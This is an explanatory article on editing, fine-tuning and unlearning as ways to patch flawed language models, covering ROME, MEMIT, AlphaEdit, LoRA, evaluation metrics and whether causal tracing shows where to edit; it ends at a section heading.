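# Weight editing, fine-tuning and unlearning as ways to patch unsafe language models

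## What it means to patch a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece comes next. Companies build chat assistants on these models, and users may find that an assistant gives a wrong figure, produces abuse or recites somebody's address. Training a large model takes too much time and money for a developer to repeat it whenever a user finds a mistake. A patch is a change the developer makes after training to correct one specific flaw without retraining the model from scratch.

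The word "patch" comes from ordinary software, and *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) takes the comparison literally. It proposes that vendors send out small safety fixes between major releases, because customers are otherwise left running a model with known gaps until the next release. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually read the faulty line of code and see what else depends on it, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training rather than from lines someone wrote. A change that fixes one flaw can therefore disturb something nobody thought to test. So it matters whether a patch works, what else it changes, and how well an outsider can check both.

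### Weights, layers and next-token training

A language model computes its output using numbers called weights. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or feed-forward part, processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both components add their output to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

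*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt ending "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which a trained model reliably completes with "Seattle". The paper's main test model, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, from 2020.

During training, the model predicts each next token in a passage of real text, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. Over an enormous body of text, the model picks up facts, habits of speech and much else through these small shifts, without anyone entering a fact at a known location in the weights.

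### Three kinds of flaw

Take an assistant with three things wrong with it.

An assistant states a maximum daily dose for a common painkiller that is twice the real one. This is a wrong association, in which the model links a subject (the drug) to the wrong object (the figure). A right answer exists and fits in a few words. A patch succeeds if the assistant gives the right figure however the user phrases the question, uses it to work out how many tablets a person may take, and still answers questions about other drugs as it did before.

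It also insults users when they provoke it. This is a bad disposition, and correcting a single sentence won't fix it because the insults and provocations vary. The patch should make the assistant insult people far less often, including under provocations the developer never tried. The assistant should also remain coherent, because a model that only repeats one word never insults anyone, and a safety classifier may well count its output as safe.

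Finally, the assistant holds private data about a person, say a woman's home address from a leaked customer file. This is unwanted knowledge, and because the address is correct, there is no better answer to replace it with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, cite several demonstrations that models memorize personal information from their training data and reproduce it under targeted attack. A patch therefore succeeds only if nobody can extract the address, which is much harder to establish than that the assistant refuses an ordinary request for it.

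### Five kinds of patch

In **locate-and-edit**, also called surgical editing, the developer chooses a small set of weights thought to hold the fact or behaviour and computes a direct change to them. Most later work builds on Meng and colleagues' ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one MLP matrix in one layer. ROME needs very little data: the new statement, some fifty short random openings to put before the subject's name so that the fix does not depend on one context, and statistics from a sample of Wikipedia text that help protect what the matrix already does. The developer ships either the full altered weights or their difference from the old ones. Meng and colleagues meant ROME, which edits one fact at a time, as a tool for studying how models store facts, and they say it is not a practical method for large-scale training.

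In **fine-tuning**, the developer continues training the model by gradient descent on examples of the wanted behaviour. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the developer ships a complete new set of weights. Constrained fine-tuning limits which weights can change, how far they can move, or how much outputs can change on other inputs. To compare with ROME, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer twice, the second time with a cap on how far any one weight could move.

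The examples come in two common forms. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts with good replies and makes those replies more probable. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It suits the insulting assistant better because the rejected replies show directly what to avoid. Preference tuning used to have two stages. Developers usually trained a separate reward model to predict which reply people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score from the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that drops the reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed copy of the starting model. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training.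 One setting controls how strongly DPO keeps the new model close to the starting one.

**LoRA.** *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which uses the same training data but leaves the original weights fixed. It adds the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A alongside a weight matrix W, so that the model computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. Training changes only B and A. In GPT-3, a square weight matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while an addition of rank 4 needs about 98,000. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can ship that small file for users to load with the original model, or add BA into W and ship ordinary weights. The file's size is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes, because the addition acts on every input that passes through the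 matrix.

**Unlearning** is defined by its aim, which is that the model no longer has, or no longer shows, specified knowledge. The developer needs examples of what the model should forget and usually also examples of what it should keep. Unlearning can use any of the techniques above, and what the developer ships depends on the technique. *LUNE* (2025) trains a LoRA addition on negative examples, while *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests ROME and two other editing methods on a benchmark of fictitious authors and concludes that the right choice depends on the use case.

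**Prompt-level fixes** leave every weight unchanged and alter what the model receives along with the user's question. The simplest is a written instruction ("do not insult the user"), which needs no training data. A developer can also keep a store of corrections. In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) propose a version in which a search step fetches the stored text closest to the question and the model judges whether it is relevant. If it is, the text goes into the prompt; if not, the model answers without it. A third option is to train a prefix, a short series of vectors placed before the user's input that need not correspond to any words. Arif and colleagues train fifty such vectors, about 0.003 percent of the size of a model with seven billion weights, first to imitate a safer model's replies and then, with DPO, to prefer them to the flawed model's own. This requires only the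 safer model's text, not its weights. The vendor ships a sentence, a store of texts or a very small file, and whoever runs the model has to apply it to every request.

### How to measure a patch

Researchers who study editing have settled on three scores, which *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines formally. Below, f is the model before the patch and f* is the model after it.

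- Efficacy (editing papers call it reliability) is the share of target inputs x for which f*(x) is the wanted output.
- Generalization is the same share over rewordings and related inputs.
- Locality is the share of unrelated inputs x for which f*(x) = f(x).

Locality measures whether the patched model's answers to unrelated questions match the ones it gave before the patch, even if those answers were wrong. If the assistant gave the wrong dose for another drug before the patch and gives the same wrong dose afterwards, that counts in the patch's favour.

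These definitions allow lenient tests. On their own benchmark, Meng et al. count an edit as effective if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even though the model might still not write the new answer. He et al. object to teacher forcing, a common shortcut in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checks only whether the model adds the next one. They make the model write out the whole answer, as it has to for a user.

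How well a patch generalizes depends on how broadly "related inputs" is defined. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, at the layers that ROME selects, and then asked it about consequences of the new facts. The model was right 73 percent of the time when the question used an alias for the subject, 8 percent when the question ran in the reverse direction, and 1 percent when the answer took one more step of reasoning. In the painkiller example, an alias would be a brand name, and the extra step would be working out the number of tablets.

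General capability needs a separate score, usually from broad tests of reading or question answering. This score can't replace a test of locality, because broad tests can miss collateral damage, meaning any unwanted change that a patch causes. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), most edited models performed much like the original on locality questions drawn from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, but questions written to test locality directly showed clear differences between the methods.

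A patch can remove unwanted knowledge, leaving nothing to recover, or only suppress it, so that someone can still recover it from the model. *LUNE* claims to remove the requested information and lists as a merit that the original weights stay unchanged. Both claims can be true of the model that users interact with, which includes the addition. But anyone who has the addition as a separate file can run the model without it and recover the woman's address.

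The same property is an advantage for auditability, which is how well a third party can identify a change, test its effects, confirm the developer's claims about it, and undo it. With a separate LoRA file, an auditor can run the model with and without the patch. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the old weights even after merging, but an auditor who receives only the merged weights doesn't have BA and can't do this.

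The following invented numbers describe a fine-tuning patch for the painkiller's dose. A developer ships the patch as a single merged set of weights.

| Measure | Test (invented) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Correct dose in 100 runs of the original question | 0 | 100 |
| Generalization | Correct answers to 100 rewordings, brand-name and tablet-counting questions | 0 | 41 |
| Locality | Unchanged answers to 100 questions about other drugs | n/a | 22 |
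| General capability | Score on a broad exam | 64% | 63% |
| Suppression or removal | Old figure reappears in 100 long or leading conversations | 100 | 38 |
| Auditability | Parts of an audit that an outsider can carry out | n/a | 1 of 4 |

The patch has made the assistant more dangerous than it was, because it also changed the assistant's answers about most other drugs, possibly to the painkiller's limit. If the developer published only the efficacy and the exam score, the patch would appear to have worked without side effects.

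Published results can be worse than this. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements that Meng and colleagues wrote to test editing, fine-tuning one layer of GPT-J made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100 percent of cases. For neighbouring subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the true answer remained more likely in only 10.3 percent of cases, down from 83.0 percent before fine-tuning. With the cap on weight changes, that figure recovered to 78.6 percent, but the edit held on only 47.9 percent of rewordings. Yao and colleagues use a stricter test of locality, which requires the output to stay the same, and their fine-tuned GPT-J scored 1.02 percent on the same dataset. Newer models also have this problem. *KLOD* (2026) reports that locality collapses severely on CounterFact with two fine-tuning editors, and its own method, designed to prevent this, reaches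 a locality of 29.45 on one current test model.

Tests on unrelated inputs may not reveal the damage a patch does, depending on which inputs are chosen. Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on unrelated facts only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent on zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark. On CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, fine-tuning the same model lowered the score from 78.1 to 40.4. Damage tends to fall on facts close to the edited one, and a fact drawn at random is unlikely to be close.

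An edit can also score high on efficacy without correcting the underlying fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed a model's answer about an actress's mother tongue from French to English. When they then asked it to complete a sentence saying what her mother tongue is *not*, it again answered "English". All nine editing methods they tried failed on such negations, across four datasets. Unedited language models often mishandle negation too, so this result alone is limited evidence that the edits are shallow. But every method also lost a significant part of its score when Liu and colleagues asked only whether the new statement was true or false. They suspect that the edit links the actress's name directly to the new answer, bypassing the rest of the sentence. An assistant patched this way would give the right dose whenever the painkiller's name came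 up, even if the question was about something else.

### The case for surgery

A surgical edit is attractive because it would fix the dose and change nothing else. This assumes that the flaw can be located in the weights and that changing the weights there doesn't affect anything else.

Meng and colleagues hypothesize that facts have a definite place in the model, with MLPs in the middle layers recalling what is stored about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Their editing results also give the second premise some support. On GPT-J, ROME's efficacy was 99.9 percent, and the true answer remained more likely than the new one for 78.9 percent of neighbouring prompts, not far below the 83.0 percent before editing. But these edits changed single facts. The researchers say they did not investigate other kinds of learned belief, such as logical or numerical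 knowledge, and an inclination to insult people is even less like a single fact.

He and colleagues doubt both premises. They write that the localized storage of facts "remains controversial" and describe a rival hypothesis in which each neuron is involved in many facts and each fact depends on many neurons, so any change to the weights must affect other knowledge. That conclusion is hard to dispute if taken strictly, since an edited matrix helps process every text the model reads. In practice, the disturbance matters only if it grows large enough to change an answer that somebody relies on.

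Either premise can fail without the other. The painkiller's dose might be stored in a place that can be found but that also holds the doses of twenty other drugs. Or an edit might work cleanly at a spot that has little to do with where the model stored the fact, in which case the search for that place was wasted effort. Full fine-tuning does not depend on the first premise, because gradient descent adjusts whichever weights reduce the error, wherever they are. Weight editing is worth the extra trouble only if it causes less collateral damage than full fine-tuning or is easier to audit.

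## How a weight edit is computed and what it guarantees

The argument that ROME should do less damage than full fine-tuning comes from linear algebra. Once a developer chooses which matrix to change and what it should output for a given input, a formula gives the edit that produces this output while changing a sample of its other outputs as little as possible.

### ROME's key, value and constraint

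ROME changes W, the second matrix in the MLP of one layer. The first half of the MLP produces a vector k for each token, and W turns k into the output Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. This description fits any matrix, so their substantive claim is the hypothesis that MLPs recall facts at the tokens of the subject's name. They chose the layer by causal tracing, which measures how much a correct answer depends on each internal state.

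To correct the painkiller's dose, the developer first finds the painkiller's key, k\*, by placing the drug's name after each of the random openings, reading k at the name's last token, and averaging the results.

The second step is to find a value v\* that represents the new fact. The developer replaces the layer's output at the drug's name with a trial vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, until the model gives the right dose. The weights stay fixed. A second term in the objective penalizes changes in the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", so that the model still treats the drug as a painkiller, but it can't guarantee this. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

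The third step inserts the pair into the matrix. Let the columns of K be the keys whose outputs should stay the same, and let V = WK be their present outputs. The new matrix W' solves a constrained least-squares problem:

```
minimise ‖W'K − V‖²   subject to   W'k* = v*
```

The squared norm is the sum of the squared changes in output. Lagrange's method adds the constraint to the objective using a vector of multipliers, Λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first line below. The old matrix satisfies the second line because V = WK. Subtracting the second line from the first, and writing C for KKᵀ (the sum of kkᵀ over the keys to preserve), gives the third.

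```
W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ
WKKᵀ = VKᵀ
(W' − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ
```

If C has an inverse, then W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Putting this into the constraint W'k\* = v\* fixes Λ, and the edit is

```
W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)
```

The column v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted output and the present one. The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how strongly each input receives this correction. For any other key k, the edited layer's output moves by the same gap multiplied by a single number, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, which can be positive or negative. This helps explain why damage tends to fall on neighbouring facts. A related drug probably has a key close to the painkiller's, so its output moves by a large fraction of the gap.

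C has to be estimated because nobody has the full list of keys a model uses. Meng and colleagues computed it from 100,000 key vectors k, which they collected at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, not only at names.

### A worked example with a two-by-two matrix

Let W be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each key's value is the key itself. The stored keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Summing kkᵀ over these keys gives the matrix C, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The edit should make the key k\* = (1, 0) return v\* = (1, 3) instead of (1, 0).

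The gap v\* − Wk\* is (0, 3). The inverse of C has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so C⁻¹k\* is (2/3, −1/3), and its product with k\* is 2/3. Dividing the row by 2/3 gives (1, −1/2). Multiplying the gap by this row adds (3, −1.5) to the second row of W and leaves the first row alone:

```
W' = |  1     0   |
     |  3   −0.5  |
```

The edit produces the target value exactly, because W' maps (1, 0) to (1, 3). It also changes the outputs for the other two stored keys, by (0, −1.5) for (0, 1) and by (0, 1.5) for (1, 1). The total squared disturbance to these two outputs is 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5.

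No exact edit can disturb the two outputs less. An exact edit must add 3 to the first entry of the second row, and it can add any number t to the second entry. Changing the first row's second entry would only add disturbance. With the first row unchanged, the two outputs shift by t and 3 + t, and the sum of the squared shifts, t² + (3 + t)², is smallest at t = −1.5.

Suppose the developer uses the identity matrix in place of C. The edit then adds (3, 0) to the second row. The key (0, 1) keeps its value, but the output for (1, 1) shifts by (0, 3), for a squared disturbance of 9. ROME's edit changes the weights more, with squared entries that sum to 11.25 rather than 9, in order to change the outputs for other keys less.

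### MEMIT: many edits over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts at once with a method they call MEMIT. It drops the exact constraint and puts old and new associations into a single sum of squared errors. With the new keys as columns of K₁ and the gaps between their wanted and present outputs as columns of R, the change to the matrix is

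```
Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹
```

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a weight λ that the developer chooses. A typical λ is 15,000, which gives the old knowledge the weight of 15,000 average keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) finds that the main difference between the methods is that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT only makes the error small.

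In the two-by-two example, using C itself as C₀, MEMIT's formula adds (1.2, −0.6) to the second row. The key (1, 0) now returns (1, 1.2), well short of the target (1, 3), partly because the formula also tries to preserve the key's old value. The disturbance to the other two keys falls to 0.72. Reducing the weight λ on the old keys to a tenth gives an output of about (1, 2.6) and a disturbance of 3.4. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches ROME's. For a single edit, λ only sets what fraction of ROME's update is applied. ROME has no such setting, since rescaling C leaves its update unchanged.

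MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes are more robust. The developer first uses gradient descent to find the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. The developer then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After changing each layer, the developer runs the model again to collect new keys, since a change in layer 3 alters the inputs to layer 4. The formula gives the best change for one layer at a time, so only this repeated measurement accounts for how the layers affect each other.

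### AlphaEdit and the null space

ROME and MEMIT allow some disturbance of old outputs, which *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove. A change Δ leaves the output for a preserved key k unchanged if Δk = 0. If the preserved keys don't span the whole space, the developer can restrict the change to directions perpendicular to all of them, which Fang and colleagues call the null space of the preserved keys. Their method multiplies the update by a projection matrix P, which removes any component outside this null space.

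Suppose the only preserved key in the example were (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) is perpendicular to it, so adding (3, −3) to the second row of W turns (1, 0) into (1, 3) and leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged. With all three stored keys, no nonzero change to W can preserve every output, because the keys span the plane.

The same appears to be true of large models. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that C typically has full rank, which means that the sampled keys span the whole space and the true null space contains only zero. ROME's derivation needs C to have full rank so that it can be inverted, but AlphaEdit's guarantee needs a null space that contains more than zero.

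AlphaEdit gets around this by treating little-used directions as unused. It computes its projection from the eigenvectors of C, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the sampled keys use it. According to a footnote in the paper, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so the researchers allowed edits along every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01.

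C in the example has eigenvalue 3 in the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 in the direction (1, −1). With a cutoff of 2, AlphaEdit would use only the second direction. An edit that produces the target output exactly then adds (3, −3) to the second row, as before. The output for the key (1, 1) stays the same, but the output for (0, 1) shifts by (0, −3), a disturbance of 9, or twice ROME's. AlphaEdit also penalizes the size of the update. With the paper's penalty, it adds only (1, −1), so the output for k\* is (1, 1) and the disturbance is 1. The compromise is much smaller in a real model, which has many more directions to choose from, because the sampled keys have almost no component in most of them. But some compromise remains, and the proof that preserved outputs stay unchanged applies only to an exact null space.

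Liu and colleagues measured how far AlphaEdit's updates moved the preserved outputs of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model over 2,000 successive edits. This leakage was above zero, grew with the number of edits, and was often larger than MEMIT's. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaEdit's projection, at its default cutoff, removed only a few dozen directions and was close to the identity matrix, which would leave the updates unchanged. When they switched the projection off and kept the size penalty, the scores for efficacy, generalization and locality stayed almost the same over most of the range they tested. When they weakened the penalty, performance collapsed. A stricter cutoff improved locality, but more edits failed because the directions it removed also carried information the edits needed.

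Both papers propose replacements for AlphaEdit, so their authors had a reason to look for faults in it, but switching off the projection is a direct test, and the result makes sense given the footnote. AlphaEdit seems to protect old knowledge mostly by keeping its edits small. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) gives a bound that fits this explanation. When the null space is approximate, the leak is at most the size of the update before projection times the size of what remains of the preserved keys after projection. A small update therefore leaks little even when the projection is poor.

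The same paper considers several parties who edit copies of one model separately and then merge their updates. Merging can break the protection even when the null space is exact, because the matrices that weight each party's contribution can move an update out of the null space. In the experiments, up to 14 percent of the merged update, measured by norm, lay outside the null space. A vendor that combines separately written patches therefore can't assume that each patch's guarantee still holds for the combination.

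### Editors that add a side memory

GRACE, the method in *Aging with GRACE* (2022), keeps a list of keys at one layer, each with a radius and a replacement value. When an input falls within a key's radius, GRACE substitutes that key's value. *WISE* (2024) copies one MLP layer, writes the edits into the copy, and uses a routing rule to send each input through the copy or the original.

Some newer models have a separate memory table that supplies a learned vector for each short run of tokens in the input. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes only this table. It solves a least-squares problem much like MEMIT's, with heavier penalties on changes to entries for short or common runs, since unrelated text is more likely to use those. A changed entry has no effect on an input that never looks it up. In principle this makes the edit exactly local, which no edit to an ordinary MLP matrix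 can be, because every token passes through that matrix. The paper treats each run of tokens as having its own vector, but practical models use hashed tables of limited size, so two different runs could share an entry.

### The objective of constrained fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs no key and no target vector. The developer searches for a change Δ to the weights that makes the wanted replies probable:

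```
minimise  (task loss of W + Δ)  +  λ × (penalty on Δ)
```

The task loss is the negative log-probability of the desired replies. The penalty can take several forms, and some versions use a hard limit instead.

Meng and colleagues set a hard limit on how far each weight could change. After each step of gradient descent, they reset any weight that had moved more than 0.0005 in GPT-2 XL, or 0.00005 in GPT-J. This guarantees that no weight ends up beyond the limit, but it doesn't cap the change in the layer's output, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large shift.

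A penalty on the sum of squared weight changes has the same weakness. Among all edits that produce the target value exactly, the one with the smallest sum of squares is computed without C, and in the worked example it causes twice as much disturbance as ROME's edit.

The developer can also penalize drift in the outputs directly. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the old and new models' next-token probabilities, averaged over a set of reference inputs. It is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities on those inputs. Unlike ROME's objective, it measures the whole model's output, so it includes the effects of later layers on the change. However, the developer has to run the model on the reference inputs throughout training.

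Yang, Fu and colleagues link the two kinds of penalty by approximating the KL divergence as a sum of squared weight changes, each multiplied by the Fisher information for that weight. The Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Their editor, FisherEdit, estimates these sensitivities once, from 1,000 MMLU exam questions, and penalizes changes to sensitive weights more heavily. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, an older technique for training a network on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. The approximation holds only for small changes, ignores interactions between weights, and depends on the questions used to estimate it. *CrispEdit* (2026) sets a limit on a related approximation and steers training towards directions in which general capabilities hardly change.

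ROME, MEMIT and FisherEdit compute their matrix update by a formula, so the same inputs always give the same update. Gradient descent on a full model doesn't guarantee this, and its result depends on how the developer runs it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that editing studies had usually trained a model on one fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Making repeated passes over all the facts largely avoided this in the best of the fine-tuning methods they tested. A developer who fine-tunes one chosen part of the model also doesn't have to sample keys, which ROME and MEMIT require.

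LoRA limits the rank of the update BA to a maximum the developer chooses. ROME's update is one column times one row, so a developer could ship it as a rank-one LoRA file. ROME computes the row from C to protect sampled outputs, while LoRA learns both factors from the training examples. A low rank may still reduce side effects. In experiments with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant, Yang, Tang and colleagues found that larger training batches improved general capability only modestly, but helped another method much more. They suggest that the low rank was already limiting the damage. But limiting the rank does not limit the size of the update.

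| Method | What holds exactly | What holds only approximately |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | The edited layer returns v\* for the key k\* | Old outputs, with the least total squared change over sampled keys |
| MEMIT | Nothing about outputs | New and old outputs, traded off by λ |
| AlphaEdit | The update stays within the chosen directions | New outputs, and old ones because the null space is approximate |
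| Fine-tuning with a weight limit | No weight moves further than the limit | The wanted reply and all other outputs |
| Fine-tuning with a drift penalty | Nothing about outputs | The wanted reply, and old outputs on reference inputs |
| LoRA | The rank of the update; the original weights stay fixed | The wanted reply; old outputs only if the training data or a penalty covers them |

### What the guarantee leaves open

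ROME guarantees only that the edited layer outputs v\* when its key is exactly k\*, which is an average over random openings. In a real question, the key at the drug's name will differ somewhat from that average, so the layer's output will differ from v\*. Whether the model then writes the right dose depends on all the layers above.

Those layers also affect whether the model keeps the behavior the developer wants to preserve. If an edit left a layer's output exactly unchanged for every token of a text, the later layers would receive the same inputs as before and the model's answer couldn't change. But an approximate guarantee allows small shifts in that output. Later layers may absorb or amplify these shifts, and the least-squares objective doesn't account for this effect.

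The objective also adds up disturbance over the sampled keys, so it protects common keys better than rare ones. Suppose the key (1, 1) in the worked example occurs nine times in the sample and (0, 1) only once. ROME's edit then adds (3, −2.7) to the second row, which shifts the common key's output by 0.3 and the rare key's by 2.7. This edit minimizes the objective because a shift in the common key is counted nine times. Suppose the rare key belongs to a seldom-mentioned drug. A sample of Wikipedia text would contain few such keys, and it may also represent computer code or casual conversation poorly. An edit can therefore have a low average disturbance and still do most of its damage where a wrong answer is dangerous.

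Each update also starts from the weights left by the previous one, so small disturbances can accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that both ROME and MEMIT increasingly affect other facts as edits are added one at a time. One remedy is to add the keys of past edits to the matrix that the formula inverts, as AlphaEdit does. Liu and colleagues prove that this keeps the total change to the weights smaller, provided that no two updates oppose each other. It slows the accumulation, but each edit still affects other facts.

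These methods also need a subject. For the painkiller, the developer can point to the drug's name, read a key there and compute a value that produces the right dose. For the woman's home address, the developer can use her name for the key, but there is no correct replacement for the address, so the developer has to invent one, such as a refusal. Meng and colleagues note that ROME needs separate edits for a fact and its reverse, so an edit at the woman's name would not change whatever the model has stored under the address, including who lives there.

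For the insulting assistant, there isn't even a key to edit, because provocations share no name at which to read one and an insult can begin after almost any word. A developer could collect keys from many provocations and give them to MEMIT, but those keys come from ordinary words that also appear in harmless conversations, so the new values would conflict directly with the outputs that C₀ protects. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because its loss applies to whole replies. Methods that edit without a subject key might avoid it too, but *CrispEdit* lists removing harmful output as future work.

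## Whether locating a mechanism shows where to edit

ROME's formula works on the matrix of any layer, so the developer has to choose the layer some other way. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which is also their main evidence that facts are stored in a definite place in the model. If tracing finds the right layer, a developer can locate a flaw and then repair it there. Since 2023, several groups have tested whether this works, with mostly negative results.

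### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher records the vector at every token after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before they enter the first layer. The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
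3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean vector at one token and one layer. The remaining layers then run normally.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried much of what the model needed. The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer to get a map of where restoration helps most. Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after restoration. The vector has recovered half of the loss:

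```
(0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5
```

Researchers can also restore only what the MLP or the attention part added to the vector. One layer adds too little to make much difference, so they usually restore several neighbouring layers together. Tracing the MLPs therefore identifies a range of layers rather than a single one.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention's. The researchers then froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state and restored the clean vectors again. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped, so their effect must have come through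 the MLPs above them.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" based its hypothesis that middle-layer MLPs recall facts on causal tracing results. It tested the hypothesis by applying ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits generalized best at the last token of the subject's name, with a peak at layer 18, close to the traced region. But the tracing and editing results are both averages over many facts, so they don't show whether a fact with an unusual trace needs an edit in an unusual place.

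### From a trace to an edit

The argument for editing where the trace is strongest has four steps:

1. Restoring a component's clean state brings back the answer.
2. So the component carries information that the model uses to answer.
3. So the component's weights store the fact.
4. The best place to change a fact is in the weights that store it, so the developer should edit this component.

The first two steps are sound for the prompt that the researcher traced. The step from information to storage is harder to justify, because a vector at layer 15 contains whatever all the lower layers put there. The experiment with frozen MLPs gives this step some support. The final step failed when *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested it fact by fact, even though it seems intuitive.

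"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so that there was stored knowledge to locate. The researchers used causal tracing to locate each fact in the model, then used ROME to edit it at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, edits at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong trace at that layer.

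At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet both methods changed facts successfully. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in edit scores, and that adding each fact's trace raised this to 94.8 percent.

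These last two figures make tracing look worse than it should. ROME averaged above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at that one layer, which left little for tracing to explain. The researchers' more informative experiments repeated the comparison with MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning, and on several editing tasks. The choice of layer accounted for 58.5 percent of the variation on average in these experiments, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

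One of those tasks was to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely. Tracing was no more useful here than before, even though this is the task where knowing a fact's location seems most likely to help. A developer who wanted the assistant to stop giving the woman's home address would therefore have little reason to choose a layer by tracing the address. Tracing was most informative, though still weakly, in a contrived task that copied the tracing procedure by requiring the model to give the right answer when noise was added to the subject's name.

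Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the layer that stores it, because all layers add to the same vector. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, an edit could work at many layers, and tracing where a fact is stored doesn't help a developer choose among them.

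Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) report an example that fits this explanation, using *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a tool for inspecting edits. They converted GPT-2 XL's vector at each layer into scores for the next token. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the token "South" (for South Africa) did not rank first until layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, "Germany" should have reached first place at about the same depth as "South" had. A causal trace would have selected layer 7 for this edit, and editing there gave similar results.

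### Unstable traces and a second kind of model

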